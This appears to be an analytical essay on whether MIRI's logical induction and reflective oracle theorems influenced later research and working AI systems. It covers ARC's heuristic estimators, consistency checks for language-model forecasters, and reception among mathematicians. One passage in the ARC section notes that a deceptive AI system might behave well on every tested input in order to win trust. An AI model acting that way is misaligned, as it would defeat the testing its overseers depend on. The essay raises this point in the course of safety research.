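### Whether a weaker criterion would do

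Garrabrant and his four coauthors were already looking for new questions in autumn 2016. In slides for a seminar, one of them, Andrew Critch, listed two ways to build on the theorem. One was to improve the theory, for instance by finding the minimal conditions a reasoner must meet. The other was to use logical inductors to ask new questions about AI alignment.

The question about minimal conditions clearly passes the first test, since nobody could ask whether the criterion was stronger than necessary before the criterion existed. The question became more pressing when a researcher who posts as Diffractor proved that no market with constant prices can be a logical inductor. Even the coherent prices that a logical inductor approaches in the long run would be exploitable if a market used them every day from the start.

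A simpler market shows how this can happen. Suppose it contains an endless list of statements, and the axioms allow any combination of them to be true. The market prices them like fair coin tosses forever. On day n, a trader spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on shares in "the first 2n statements are all true", which cost 4⁻ⁿ dollars each, so it gets 2ⁿ shares. Its total spending never reaches a dollar, but if all the statements are true, the value of its holdings grows without limit. No proof will ever rule out that they are all true, so the market is exploitable by definition, even though the trader may never collect anything.

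The final prices of a logical inductor are less naive than this. But a trader can use any fixed prices to find combinations of statements to which those prices assign low probability. If the trader chooses badly, it can sell the shares back for what it paid and choose again, because the prices never change.

It seems odd for a criterion of good reasoning to rule out the conclusions a good reasoner eventually reaches. One response is to relax the criterion to allow constant prices. A researcher who worked on such a version with Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, reported that this changes less than one might expect.

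Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor relative to a single deductive process, so someone who knows in advance what that process will prove can build the answers into the prices. Finding one general method that works for every deductive process is much harder. The reported theorem is that any method that meets the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original criterion for every deductive process, even if no program can carry out the method.

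Weakening the criterion would therefore admit no new general methods, only prices tailored to particular deductive processes. The researcher concluded that the original paper should have focused on the universal version, which its algorithm already satisfies. This improves our understanding by identifying which part of the definition matters. It doesn't answer Rob's complaint on the forum, since the universal version is also only about the long run.

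However, it's hard to give this answer full credit, because the researcher stated it from memory, warned that it might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that nobody had written it up. Thurston thought a theorem was wasted if nobody else learned it, and an outsider can't learn much from this one.

### Computing limits and decisions

Critch returned to logical induction in 2020 with David Krueger, who was not one of the original authors. In their research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), they asked for upper bounds and for estimates of the computing power involved. The logical induction criterion sets only a minimum standard for a reasoner, but someone trying to keep an AI system under control would also want to know the most it could work out with a given amount of computation.

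This request does worse on the first test, because computer scientists had long studied how much computation various tasks require. Nobody appears to have answered it for logical inductors. The closest result is by Oesterheld and colleagues, on the running time of their boundedly rational agents.

How an agent should make decisions is a better example of a question that the theorem made precise. Soares reported in September 2016 that MIRI's progress on logical uncertainty had produced new ideas in decision theory, though they were at "a very early stage". An agent that makes decisions using a logical inductor has to compare actions it will take with actions it won't, and the market gives a definite number for each.

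Those numbers can be badly wrong. Suppose action B would go well nine times in ten, but the market prices "the agent takes B" at 0.1 cents and "the agent takes B and it goes well" at 0.01 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives B only a 10% chance of going well, so the agent avoids it. A trader who knows better could buy shares in the second statement, but they pay nothing unless the agent takes B, which the agent never does. Nobody can make money by correcting the mistake, so it can last.

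Long before 2016, philosophers had worried about actions not taken, but they could not have described this failure of market prices. Oesterheld and Conitzer, two outsiders, worked on the problem with Demski. Their agents have to keep testing attractive options, so a bad estimate can't make them avoid B forever. This shows how such an agent could learn to choose well, but it doesn't determine what a logical inductor should believe about an action it will never take, which apparently remains an open question.

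### A reasoner that true statements cannot mislead

Demski also worked on a puzzle about a Bayesian reasoner that starts with computable probabilities for mathematical statements and updates them whenever it sees a proof. Someone who controls the order of the proofs can push its belief in a statement up and down as many times as they like without telling it anything false. Demski called this weakness "trollability".

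Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of one half to a statement A that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The troll finds a consequence B of A that the reasoner thinks is at most 50% likely if A is true, then shows the reasoner a proof that A implies B. The proof eliminates at least half of the probability the reasoner had given to A, so the probability of A falls to a third or less. The troll can then use consequences of "not A" in the same way to push it back up.

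A suitable B always exists. If the reasoner gave every consequence of A a conditional probability above 50%, it would give every statement that contradicts A one below 50%. A program could then use the reasoner to separate the two groups, but no program can do this for a consistent theory that includes arithmetic.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that the reasoner can still be trolled if it updates on "this statement is provable" instead of on the statement itself. A logical inductor resists the troll because its prices converge for every deductive process, but it doesn't update by the ordinary Bayesian rule. Demski had left open whether a Bayesian reasoner could resist if it took other information into account. *An Untrollable Mathematician* credits Eisenstat with showing that one can, using a simple set of starting probabilities and a Bayesian way of updating them. This reasoner's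 beliefs also converge to a coherent distribution.

Someone who had not written the logical induction paper clearly answered this question. But the question does poorly on the first test, because one can state it entirely in terms of Bayesian probabilities and proofs. Logical induction may have made a positive answer seem more likely, since it was already an example of a reasoner that nobody could troll.

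Questions about the criterion itself are the most certain to be new, but they matter mainly to people who already care about logical inductors. People could often have asked the more widely important questions without the theorem. Among these examples, questions about decision-making come closest to being both new and widely important.

### Heuristic estimates as a rival

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, has worked on a problem that sounds much like logical uncertainty. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how to reasonably estimate a mathematical quantity when nobody can prove its value. Christiano also co-wrote the 2015 paper on reflective oracles.

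Mathematicians often do this informally. Numbers near 10,000 have about a one in nine chance of being prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated, both should hold for about one number in 85. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many such pairs. It also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until we take into account that one of the two numbers must be even. The estimate is therefore always open to revision. For pairs x and x + 2, the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

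Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a statement and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. Always guessing the midpoint of the provable range doesn't work. Suppose A and B can each be 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint rule gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had them all.

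They think work like logical induction mostly establishes coherence and captures learning from experience. A logical inductor would not change its probability for a statement about primes just because it had been shown the argument above. It would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had made good predictions. They think the theory might help clarify what to expect of an estimator, but say that logical inductors "do not constitute a good heuristic estimator themselves".

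Logical induction therefore deserves little credit for ARC's question. Christiano and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Terence Tao, who described it in 2012, and say they propose no change to his rules. ARC's follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the trust that logical inductors have in their later beliefs. But *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* says the inspiration was a standard rule of probability, by which a Bayesian's current estimate equals the expected value of their later estimate.

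By 2025 ARC's approach had moved further from logical induction. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new goal of estimating a neural network's average output from its internal structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would in the same computing time. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones.

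For example, suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a rough argument about its structure suggests an average output of zero. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation of why the network outputs 1. In the long run, a logical inductor would behave like the sampling method, because traders who bet on a reliable pattern make money.

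ARC's safety reason for rejecting this kind of learning is that a deceptive AI system might behave well on every tested input, and a reasoner that learns from the system's record would come to trust it. Understanding a system's structure can also reveal risks too rare for testing to find. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding the catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who understood the structure could estimate each failure separately with about three million runs in total. Logical induction and heuristic estimation are therefore better seen as rivals. Both assign probabilities to facts that logic has settled, but they differ on whether past success is enough reason for trust.

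The new goal helped ARC in roughly the way Yudkowsky had hoped a well-posed problem would. ARC had no particular benchmark for its methods before, and now it could ask whether an algorithm beat sampling on a given kind of network. It soon had some answers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from 2026, gives an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights if they are wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems with random parameters.

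Outsiders have also taken up these questions. ARC and the platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists a related paper by John Dunbar.

The problem remains unsolved for trained networks, which are what matter for safety. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the group still lacked a clear definition of "mechanistic" and had no fully understood, non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. The researcher added that continued failure to find such an example would be "a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has written a series of posts on the obstacles ARC faces. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant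 chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

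## Checking whether anything reached working AI systems

ARC can check whether its theory is useful by comparing an estimator with sampling on an actual neural network. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, proposed a similarly practical test for HRAD. He asked whether anyone had used a "complete axiomatic" description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, or to design a system that avoided the problem. He meant a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, chosen because researchers find the axioms or their consequences desirable.

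Dewey had found no examples, even for AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which he considered very close to HRAD. He gave several reasons to expect this to continue. Researchers found it extremely hard to relate leading machine learning systems to such descriptions, and they had learned less from trying than from other theory and experiments. The descriptions might also require so much computation that engineers could use only approximations, which might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He admitted that he had not gathered evidence on this point. Finally, the concepts might not fit. Someone could perhaps describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and still learn nothing about how it works or fails.

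He also argued that if HRAD was going to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should already apply to current systems, especially if advanced AI came soon and resembled them. We can therefore test his doubt before advanced AI exists.

Dewey thought work on logical uncertainty might still become a useful source of inspiration, as two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was. He considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making. He also accepted that people might not have tried hard enough to apply such theories, and said that serious attempts to do so were most likely to change his mind.

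### Working inwards from an ideal

The year before, Soares had answered a similar complaint from a reviewer of an earlier MIRI paper on logical uncertainty, who objected that algorithms that enumerate all proofs take exponential time. Soares replied that "we're not looking for practical algorithms" and that MIRI was starting with ideals like Solomonoff induction and "working inwards". He counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress because, unlike Solomonoff induction, a computer could run it in principle.

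Another reviewer preferred research like the work on double Q-learning. In Q-learning, a system learns from experience how valuable each action is, but tends to overestimate those values. Double Q-learning corrects the error, and applying it to modern systems improved their performance. The reviewer saw an analogy with overconfidence in a reasoning system. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

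He also argued for the ideal models. Real systems will rely on heuristics, but if a heuristic approximates a method that would fail even with unlimited computing power, the heuristic will probably fail too. In a 2017 reply to Dewey, he suggested that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as tree search and penalties for complexity. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help the way Bayesian justifications help in modern machine learning.

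This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a usable algorithm in 2016. But "working inwards" implies that the results should get closer to practice over time, and after ten years it is reasonable to check whether they have.

### What counts as transfer

A method's resemblance to logical induction is poor evidence that it drew on logical induction, because some similar methods are older. Garrabrant and colleagues note that logical induction resembles existing ways of combining many predictors. They also credit Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who in 2012 used market mechanisms to design a learning algorithm that bets on events.

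A stricter test is whether the practice would exist in the same form if nobody had proved the theorem. The most direct evidence of the theorem's influence is a designer's statement that it was a reason for a design choice. If the designer credits other sources, an assessor can check whether those sources would have been enough to produce the practice, and whether people who didn't use the theorem arrived at much the same practice.

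This check is narrower than Dewey's test in one respect, because a theorem that explained why an existing method works would pass his test even if engineers had found the method without it.

### Betting against language models

Logical induction's most likely contribution to working AI systems is a way of scoring AI forecasters. We can check today whether a forecaster's answers about 2028 are consistent with each other, without waiting to see which were right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Two of these researchers had worked on an earlier set of checks in 2023, which used a separate improvised score for each check.

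If the forecaster sold unlimited bets at fixed prices, any inconsistency would be worth an infinite profit, and the score could not separate small errors from large ones. The researchers therefore imagine a market maker whose prices move as the trader buys. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p earns

ln(p / p₀) dollars if the statement is true,

ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) dollars if it is false.

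Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. Adding the profits on the two bets gives

ln(p / 0.5) + ln(p / 0.4) = ln(p² / 0.2) if the statement is true,

ln((1 − p) / 0.5) + ln((1 − p) / 0.6) = ln((1 − p)² / 0.3) if it is false.

The first profit rises with p and the second falls, so the trader's guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. That happens when p / (1 − p) = √(0.2 / 0.3), which gives p ≈ 0.449. Either way the trader then earns

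ln(0.449² / 0.2) ≈ 0.01,

or about one cent. Paleka and colleagues use this as their threshold, and count any set of answers that scores 0.01 or more as a failure.

Small errors score very low. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 miss a total of 1 by 0.01 and score only 0.0001, a hundredth of the score for 0.5 and 0.6, which miss by 0.1. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss by 0.1, but they score about 0.057, more than five times as much as 0.5 and 0.6.

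The researchers applied ten checks to fifteen forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. In the table, a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

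| Check | What consistency requires | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
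| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits that P and Q allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | "P and Q" equals P times "Q given P" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
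| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predict accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the simple negation check correlates with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. Part of the overall correlation exists because better models do better at everything. For comparison, a model's error rate on a standard test of general knowledge correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined checks.

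### Correcting one inconsistency at a time

The same calculation can correct a forecast. In the example above, the trader's best price for the statement was 0.449, so a corrected forecaster could answer 0.449 instead of 0.5. Paleka and colleagues built such a forecaster, which asks a model related questions, finds the trader's best prices and returns the corrected answer. They could also repeat the procedure on the corrected answers.

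They tried it on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. After four rounds of correction against negations, the average negation score on the news questions fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But the score on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131, the average over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Correcting against expected evidence did better, with an average of 0.017 and a Brier score of 0.173. Overall, they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks the procedure had not targeted.

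Correcting one inconsistency can create another. Suppose a forecaster gives P a probability of 0.5, "Q given P" 0.6 and "P and Q" 0.3, which is consistent because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If a correction lowers P to 0.45 and leaves the other two alone, the product falls to 0.27, which no longer matches the 0.3 given to "P and Q".

Logical induction solves this problem in theory, because its algorithm sets prices against all efficient traders together instead of one at a time. The forecasting team didn't use that solution, and finding the fixed point it requires would have taken far too much computation. Even the team's own method would have cost about $2,500 per question with all ten checks applied for four rounds.

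### Where the forecasting measure came from

Paleka and colleagues motivate their score with Dutch book arguments, citing an encyclopedia article by Susan Vineberg. They take the market maker from Robin Hanson's 2002 work on scoring rules. They do not cite logical induction.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, who developed the measure with Daniel Paleka and devised the correction method, already knew the theorem from his paper with Tran-Thanh on unsettled claims, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. The theorem may well have encouraged him to think about forecasts as markets.

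Still, logical induction could not have supplied this measure, because its criterion ignores any finite number of days and so gives no score to a handful of forecasts made on one day. The score needs only the Dutch book tradition and Hanson's market maker. This is not transfer by the stricter test, and it would not count even as a passing citation under the grades for reuse in later research.

Later work on the same problem supports this. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, built a similar measure from a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937, and they don't cite logical induction either. They asked fifteen models for the probabilities of various stock returns. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader can buy a third of a share in each narrow range and sell a third of a share in the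 wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the trader keeps

(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 across the models, and the more consistent ones again tended to be more accurate. Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar name the 2024 study as the closest work to their own, so their discovery was not wholly independent, but their derivation relies only on de Finetti's work. They also found that asking one model all fourteen questions about the next day's return in a single query nearly eliminated the inconsistency.

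### A training method that credits logical induction

Daniel Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also takes its measure of inconsistency from the de Finetti tradition, but it borrows an intuition from logical induction. Dragonevskiy cites logical induction's efficient traders, together with another model of reasoners with limited computing power, and writes "We borrow both intuitions". He then uses a trader to train language models.

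Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training makes some inconsistency unavoidable. Suppose two authors with different styles each wrote half of a model's training text, and one asserts a claim that the other denies. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of, say, 60% when a question resembles the first author's style and 40% when it resembles the second's. A trader can buy the claim at 40 cents, sell it at 60 and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data doesn't help, because the model is already predicting its training text correctly.

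In his method, the model assigns probabilities to claims and their negations, and to the same claim in two question formats. A trader makes the most profitable bets against these probabilities, and training penalises the model for the trader's profit. In the first experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, inconsistency between claims and negations almost vanished. But in two of the four runs, the model became consistent in a useless way, either by giving 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the facts.

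Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims whose truth he knew. Over ten runs, the trader's average profit between question formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained without either penalty, and accuracy on facts was about the same (85% and 83%). The accuracy penalty alone left that profit at 0.137, so the improvement came from the trader. In a further experiment, a small network learned to choose the bets. Nobody told it which ones were logically valid, but the share of its budget on valid bets rose from about half to 75%.

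This is the clearest case of a working method whose designer names logical induction as an influence. It is harder to argue that the method needed the theorem. Dragonevskiy limits how many claims a trader may combine and asks whether it can make a guaranteed profit immediately, whereas logical induction limits the trader's computing time and asks about its profit in the long run. His proofs use nothing from the logical induction paper, and Paleka and colleagues had already suggested training against an adversary that looks for checks a model will fail.

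The useless runs illustrate how this differs from logical induction. A logical inductor can't price a provable sentence at 50 cents forever, but Dragonevskiy's trader profits only from contradictions, so it can't penalize a model that answers 50% to everything. The accuracy penalty has to discourage such answers instead. He cites 1998 research on calibration for this part of the theory.

The method therefore fits the role that Dewey allowed, a source of inspiration. It is still an experiment on small models. Dragonevskiy has not tested it on free text, and it doesn't stop a model from being consistently wrong.

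### From reflective oracles to trained agents

The path from reflective oracles to a working system is longer but easier to follow, because one team at Google took the last two steps. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) used what they call the "landmark mathematical construction" of reflective oracles in their theory of agents that predict their own actions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) then introduced a training algorithm that they say was inspired by that theory. All seven people who wrote the 2026 paper had also worked on the 2025 one.

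Their algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains one model to predict an agent's observations, rewards and actions together. To choose an action, the agent starts from the model's prediction of what it will do and shifts the odds towards actions with better expected results:

new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(β × estimated value).

Suppose the model predicts cooperation and defection with equal probability and estimates their values at 3 and 2. With β = 1, the agent cooperates about 73% of the time. The team then retrains the model on the resulting games, so that its predictions reflect the improved behaviour.

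The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. In half of the games they faced another learning agent, and in the other half they faced a simple opponent that reacted only to the previous round. The agents learned to cooperate when they weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. When the researchers told them, or removed the simple opponents, the agents ended up defecting.

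According to the team, an agent that adapts to unknown opponents during a game can be extorted by an opponent that exploits that adaptation. Each learning agent therefore learns to extort, and when two of them meet, they push each other towards cooperation.

None of this depends on reflective oracles, because the mixture of opponents produced the result. Weis and colleagues ran the same experiment with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't predict its own actions, and those agents learned to cooperate too.

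Predictive Policy Improvement has a more plausible link to reflective oracles, but it draws mostly on another part of the 2025 theory. Meulemans and colleagues first describe agents that predict themselves and work out how they behave, assuming that each agent's hypotheses include the true world. They later use reflective oracles to show that a very broad class of hypotheses can satisfy this assumption. The training algorithm uses self-prediction, which the theory introduces before the oracles, and adapts a reinforcement learning method from 2018. A team that had never heard of reflective oracles could have written it, although the theorem may have given this team more confidence in the theory.

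Weis and colleagues come close to the explanatory part of Dewey's test. They analyse where their algorithm settles and relate the result to a kind of equilibrium from the 2025 paper. So a theory that grew partly out of HRAD now describes some agents that a computer can train, though they are small and play a simple game. This kind of equilibrium also belongs to the part of the theory that assumes its hypotheses are broad enough.

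### No sign of use in evaluations or safety cases

Apart from these two experimental methods, neither theorem appears to be a stated reason for a design choice in any training method, evaluation or safety case from 2025 or 2026. A safety case, which is a written argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use, would be the most natural place for a guarantee about reasoning to appear.

How much this null result counts against the theorems depends on how many people tried to use them. The result would be strong evidence that the theorems don't apply to real systems if many teams had tried and given up. Hardly anyone seems to have tried, though failed attempts often go unpublished, so the result may partly reflect a lack of interest.

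Even so, Dewey's argument from current systems is stronger now than when he made it. AI systems have become far more capable since 2017, and they are still neural networks that learn from data. People have had many more chances to notice if the two theorems could help make such systems safe. Soares's reply is still consistent with the evidence, but he gave no date by which the work should reach practice, so no delay could contradict it.

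## Reading recognition from mathematicians and computer scientists

Someone who can't judge a theorem directly, and finds little sign of it in working AI systems, may ask what outside experts thought of it. An expert's approval can mean that the proof is correct, that the result is difficult or deep, or that it helps with the problem that motivated it. Logicians and game theorists are well placed to judge correctness and difficulty, but they seldom have reason to judge whether a theorem helps make AI safe.

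In *Math for AI safety*, his 2026 invitation to other mathematicians, Lionel Levine gives an example of how a proof can be correct without being relevant. He imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician needed. Checking the proof more carefully would not help, because the mistake is in the choice of statement. This can happen more easily in AI safety, where the motivating problem usually exists only in prose.

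Reviewers also tend to assess the question a paper addresses. The main paper on reflective oracles was about the foundations of game theory, and the conference paper on logical induction was about how to reason without knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. Neither abstract mentions safety, so a reviewer could accept both papers without forming a view on alignment.

### Where the two theorems appeared

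The work on reflective oracles was presented at conferences. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, presented their version of AIXI at a conference on artificial general intelligence in July. The main result followed in October at LORI, a workshop in Taipei. LORI suited the subject, since van der Hoek, Holliday and Wang (2015), in *Logic, Rationality, and Interaction*, describe its field as the place where logic meets game theory, epistemology, computer science and AI.

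Acceptance at LORI 2015 is better evidence that reviewers liked the idea of reflective oracles than that they checked the proof that one oracle can answer every query consistently. The call for papers on the Logic List allowed twelve pages plus references. In dblp's table of contents, the reflective oracles paper takes up five pages, among seven short items at the end of the volume, while the other papers run from 8 to 14 pages. Five pages leave little room for the proof, which Fallenstein and colleagues put in an appendix to a longer version that they posted online about three months after the workshop's submission deadline.

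The solution to the grain of truth problem appeared at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which MIRI counted among the top venues for its work. UAI reviews full papers, so its review was probably the most demanding that either theorem received. MIRI announced that the paper resolved "a longstanding open problem in game theory". But Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the paper had not proved the result for the players Kalai and Lehrer originally described.

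Logical induction has a thinner record. In a 2016 forum thread, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a MIRI staff member wrote that the long paper was "being submitted to journals". No journal version seems to have appeared, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the paper a preprint on their web page for it. A short version appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on reasoning about rationality and knowledge that draws economists, philosophers and computer scientists. Garrabrant and colleagues left all the proofs out of that version for lack of space and referred readers to the preprint. TARK's reviewers could judge whether the criterion was interesting, but their acceptance is only weak evidence that the proof is correct.

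This is a weak reason to doubt the theorem. The central argument is fairly short, other researchers have restated the algorithm in full, and even the forum critic who thought the guarantees useless accepted the proofs. Reflective oracles have similar support, because Wyeth and colleagues proved a more general existence theorem. Researchers who rework a proof for their own purposes provide better evidence that it is correct than a conference acceptance does.

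Journal review can also miss errors. In 2019 Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, published a theorem in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* about programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. Earlier work had shown that two such programs cooperate if they can search through proofs of any length, and Critch's version covers programs that search only up to a fixed length. In July 2026 an AI model that Levine was using to check open problems found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions, and a version of the theorem now has a machine-checked proof.

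### The n-Category Café discussion

The best-known early notice of logical induction among mathematicians was Qiaochu Yuan's post of 19 September 2016 on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Yuan wrote that he was excited by the ideas and hoped they would get more attention from mathematicians. He speculated that the ideas might clarify the informal probability arguments mathematicians make about conjectures, such as John Conway and Kent Boklan's argument that nobody will find another Fermat prime.

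Yuan had ties to MIRI that his post doesn't mention. In the forum thread about publication, MIRI's Nate Soares confirmed that Yuan had done an unpaid internship there in 2013, had sometimes tutored its staff under contract, and had attended three early workshops. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists him at two in 2013 and one in May 2014. The omission weakens the post as an independent endorsement, though it doesn't make his explanation less accurate. Critics complained that much of the early praise came from MIRI's circle.

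The comments are more useful. MIRI does not name David Corfield, Mike Shulman or Terence Tao as participants, though John Baez had attended one workshop in December 2013. None of the four claimed to have checked the proof. Shulman wrote that he had read nothing about how the algorithm worked, so he could not judge whether it could detect analogies. The four mostly discussed whether logical induction captures how mathematicians form beliefs, which concerns its relevance to mathematical reasoning rather than to AI safety.

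Corfield, a philosopher who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, gave an example. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, it gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the formula is wrong but passes anyway. Your confidence should then rise to

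0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

You already knew the area of the ring, but you have learned that your formula agrees with it. Corfield thought one of the most interesting parts of the subject was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture. He expected little help from logical induction, because nobody can direct the algorithm towards a chosen conjecture. He also stressed analogy. Leonhard Euler found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x like an ordinary polynomial, long before a theorem justified this.

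Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another coauthor, replied that a logical inductor detects any analogy that an efficient program can write down as two matching lists of statements. If the nth statements in the two lists are usually true or false together, their prices on day n become close in the long run, except where the market has found a better way to predict the differences. Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take this form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making creative leaps, an efficient trader could presumably use it too, and the market would have to become at least as accurate as the trader.

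Tao's comment shows that attention from a famous mathematician can be little evidence of a result's value, since he gave no opinion of logical induction. He pointed to a different approach by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which he said did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended looking at what economists had done on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited reasoning power. Soares answered that he was hopeful that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and the discussion ends with him asking Baez which directions Baez would like to see.

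### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* gives logical induction one paragraph, in a section on programs that can read each other's source code. Such a program may need to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate before it can prove whether the opponent will. Levine presents logical induction as "one answer" to how the program could assign that probability.

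This recognises relevance as well as mathematical quality, and Levine is not on MIRI's list of workshop participants. But the example is a hard case for a theorem about the long run, which gives no guarantee to an agent that must decide by a fixed date whether to trust one particular opponent.

Levine's choice of open problems is more informative than the paragraph, because it shows where he thinks mathematicians should spend their time. None of his eight problems builds on logical induction. One is about Critch's theorem on cooperating programs, one is about inferring an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, and the other six are about how neural networks represent concepts and which solutions training finds.

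Levine's problem about cooperating programs belongs to the same MIRI tradition as the two theorems. He asks for an explicit bound on the length of the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion, given a proof of its assumption that is k symbols long. He wants to turn "a possibility theorem into a budget". Rob and Alex asked for something similar in the forum dispute over logical induction, but Levine doesn't pose the corresponding problem about logical inductors to mathematicians.

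He doesn't mention reflective oracles, although his section on game theory deals with the same problem of programs that try to predict each other. In one solution he describes, each program runs the other's code, but with some small probability it acts without doing so. If that probability is 5%, the chain of programs running one another ends after 20 programs on average. Reflective oracles also use randomness to avoid an endless loop, but they need a device that nobody can build, so a mathematician who wants to study systems that could exist has an obvious reason to prefer the simulation.

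Levine also discusses agents with limited computing power. Soares had hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of such agents, but it doesn't appear in that part of the survey. Levine instead cites work on bounded rationality from economics, then develops an account from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. So he knows the theorem and thinks it worth explaining, but he doesn't build other work on it.

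### Recognition from neighbouring fields

Computability theorists could find interesting questions in reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues list the oracles' computability properties among the subjects that still need clarifying. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, but others are not, and a theorem from the 2015 paper shows why.

Suppose we have an endless list of programs that each toss a fair coin and output the result, and we ask a reflective oracle whether each program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. The probability is exactly one half, so the oracle may give any answer. We can therefore choose the answers to spell out any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, whatever answers we fix for some queries, there is an oracle that keeps them and satisfies the conditions for all the others. So for any sequence, however hard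 to compute, some reflective oracle contains it. No single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, but a suitably chosen oracle could have the solutions stored in its answers.

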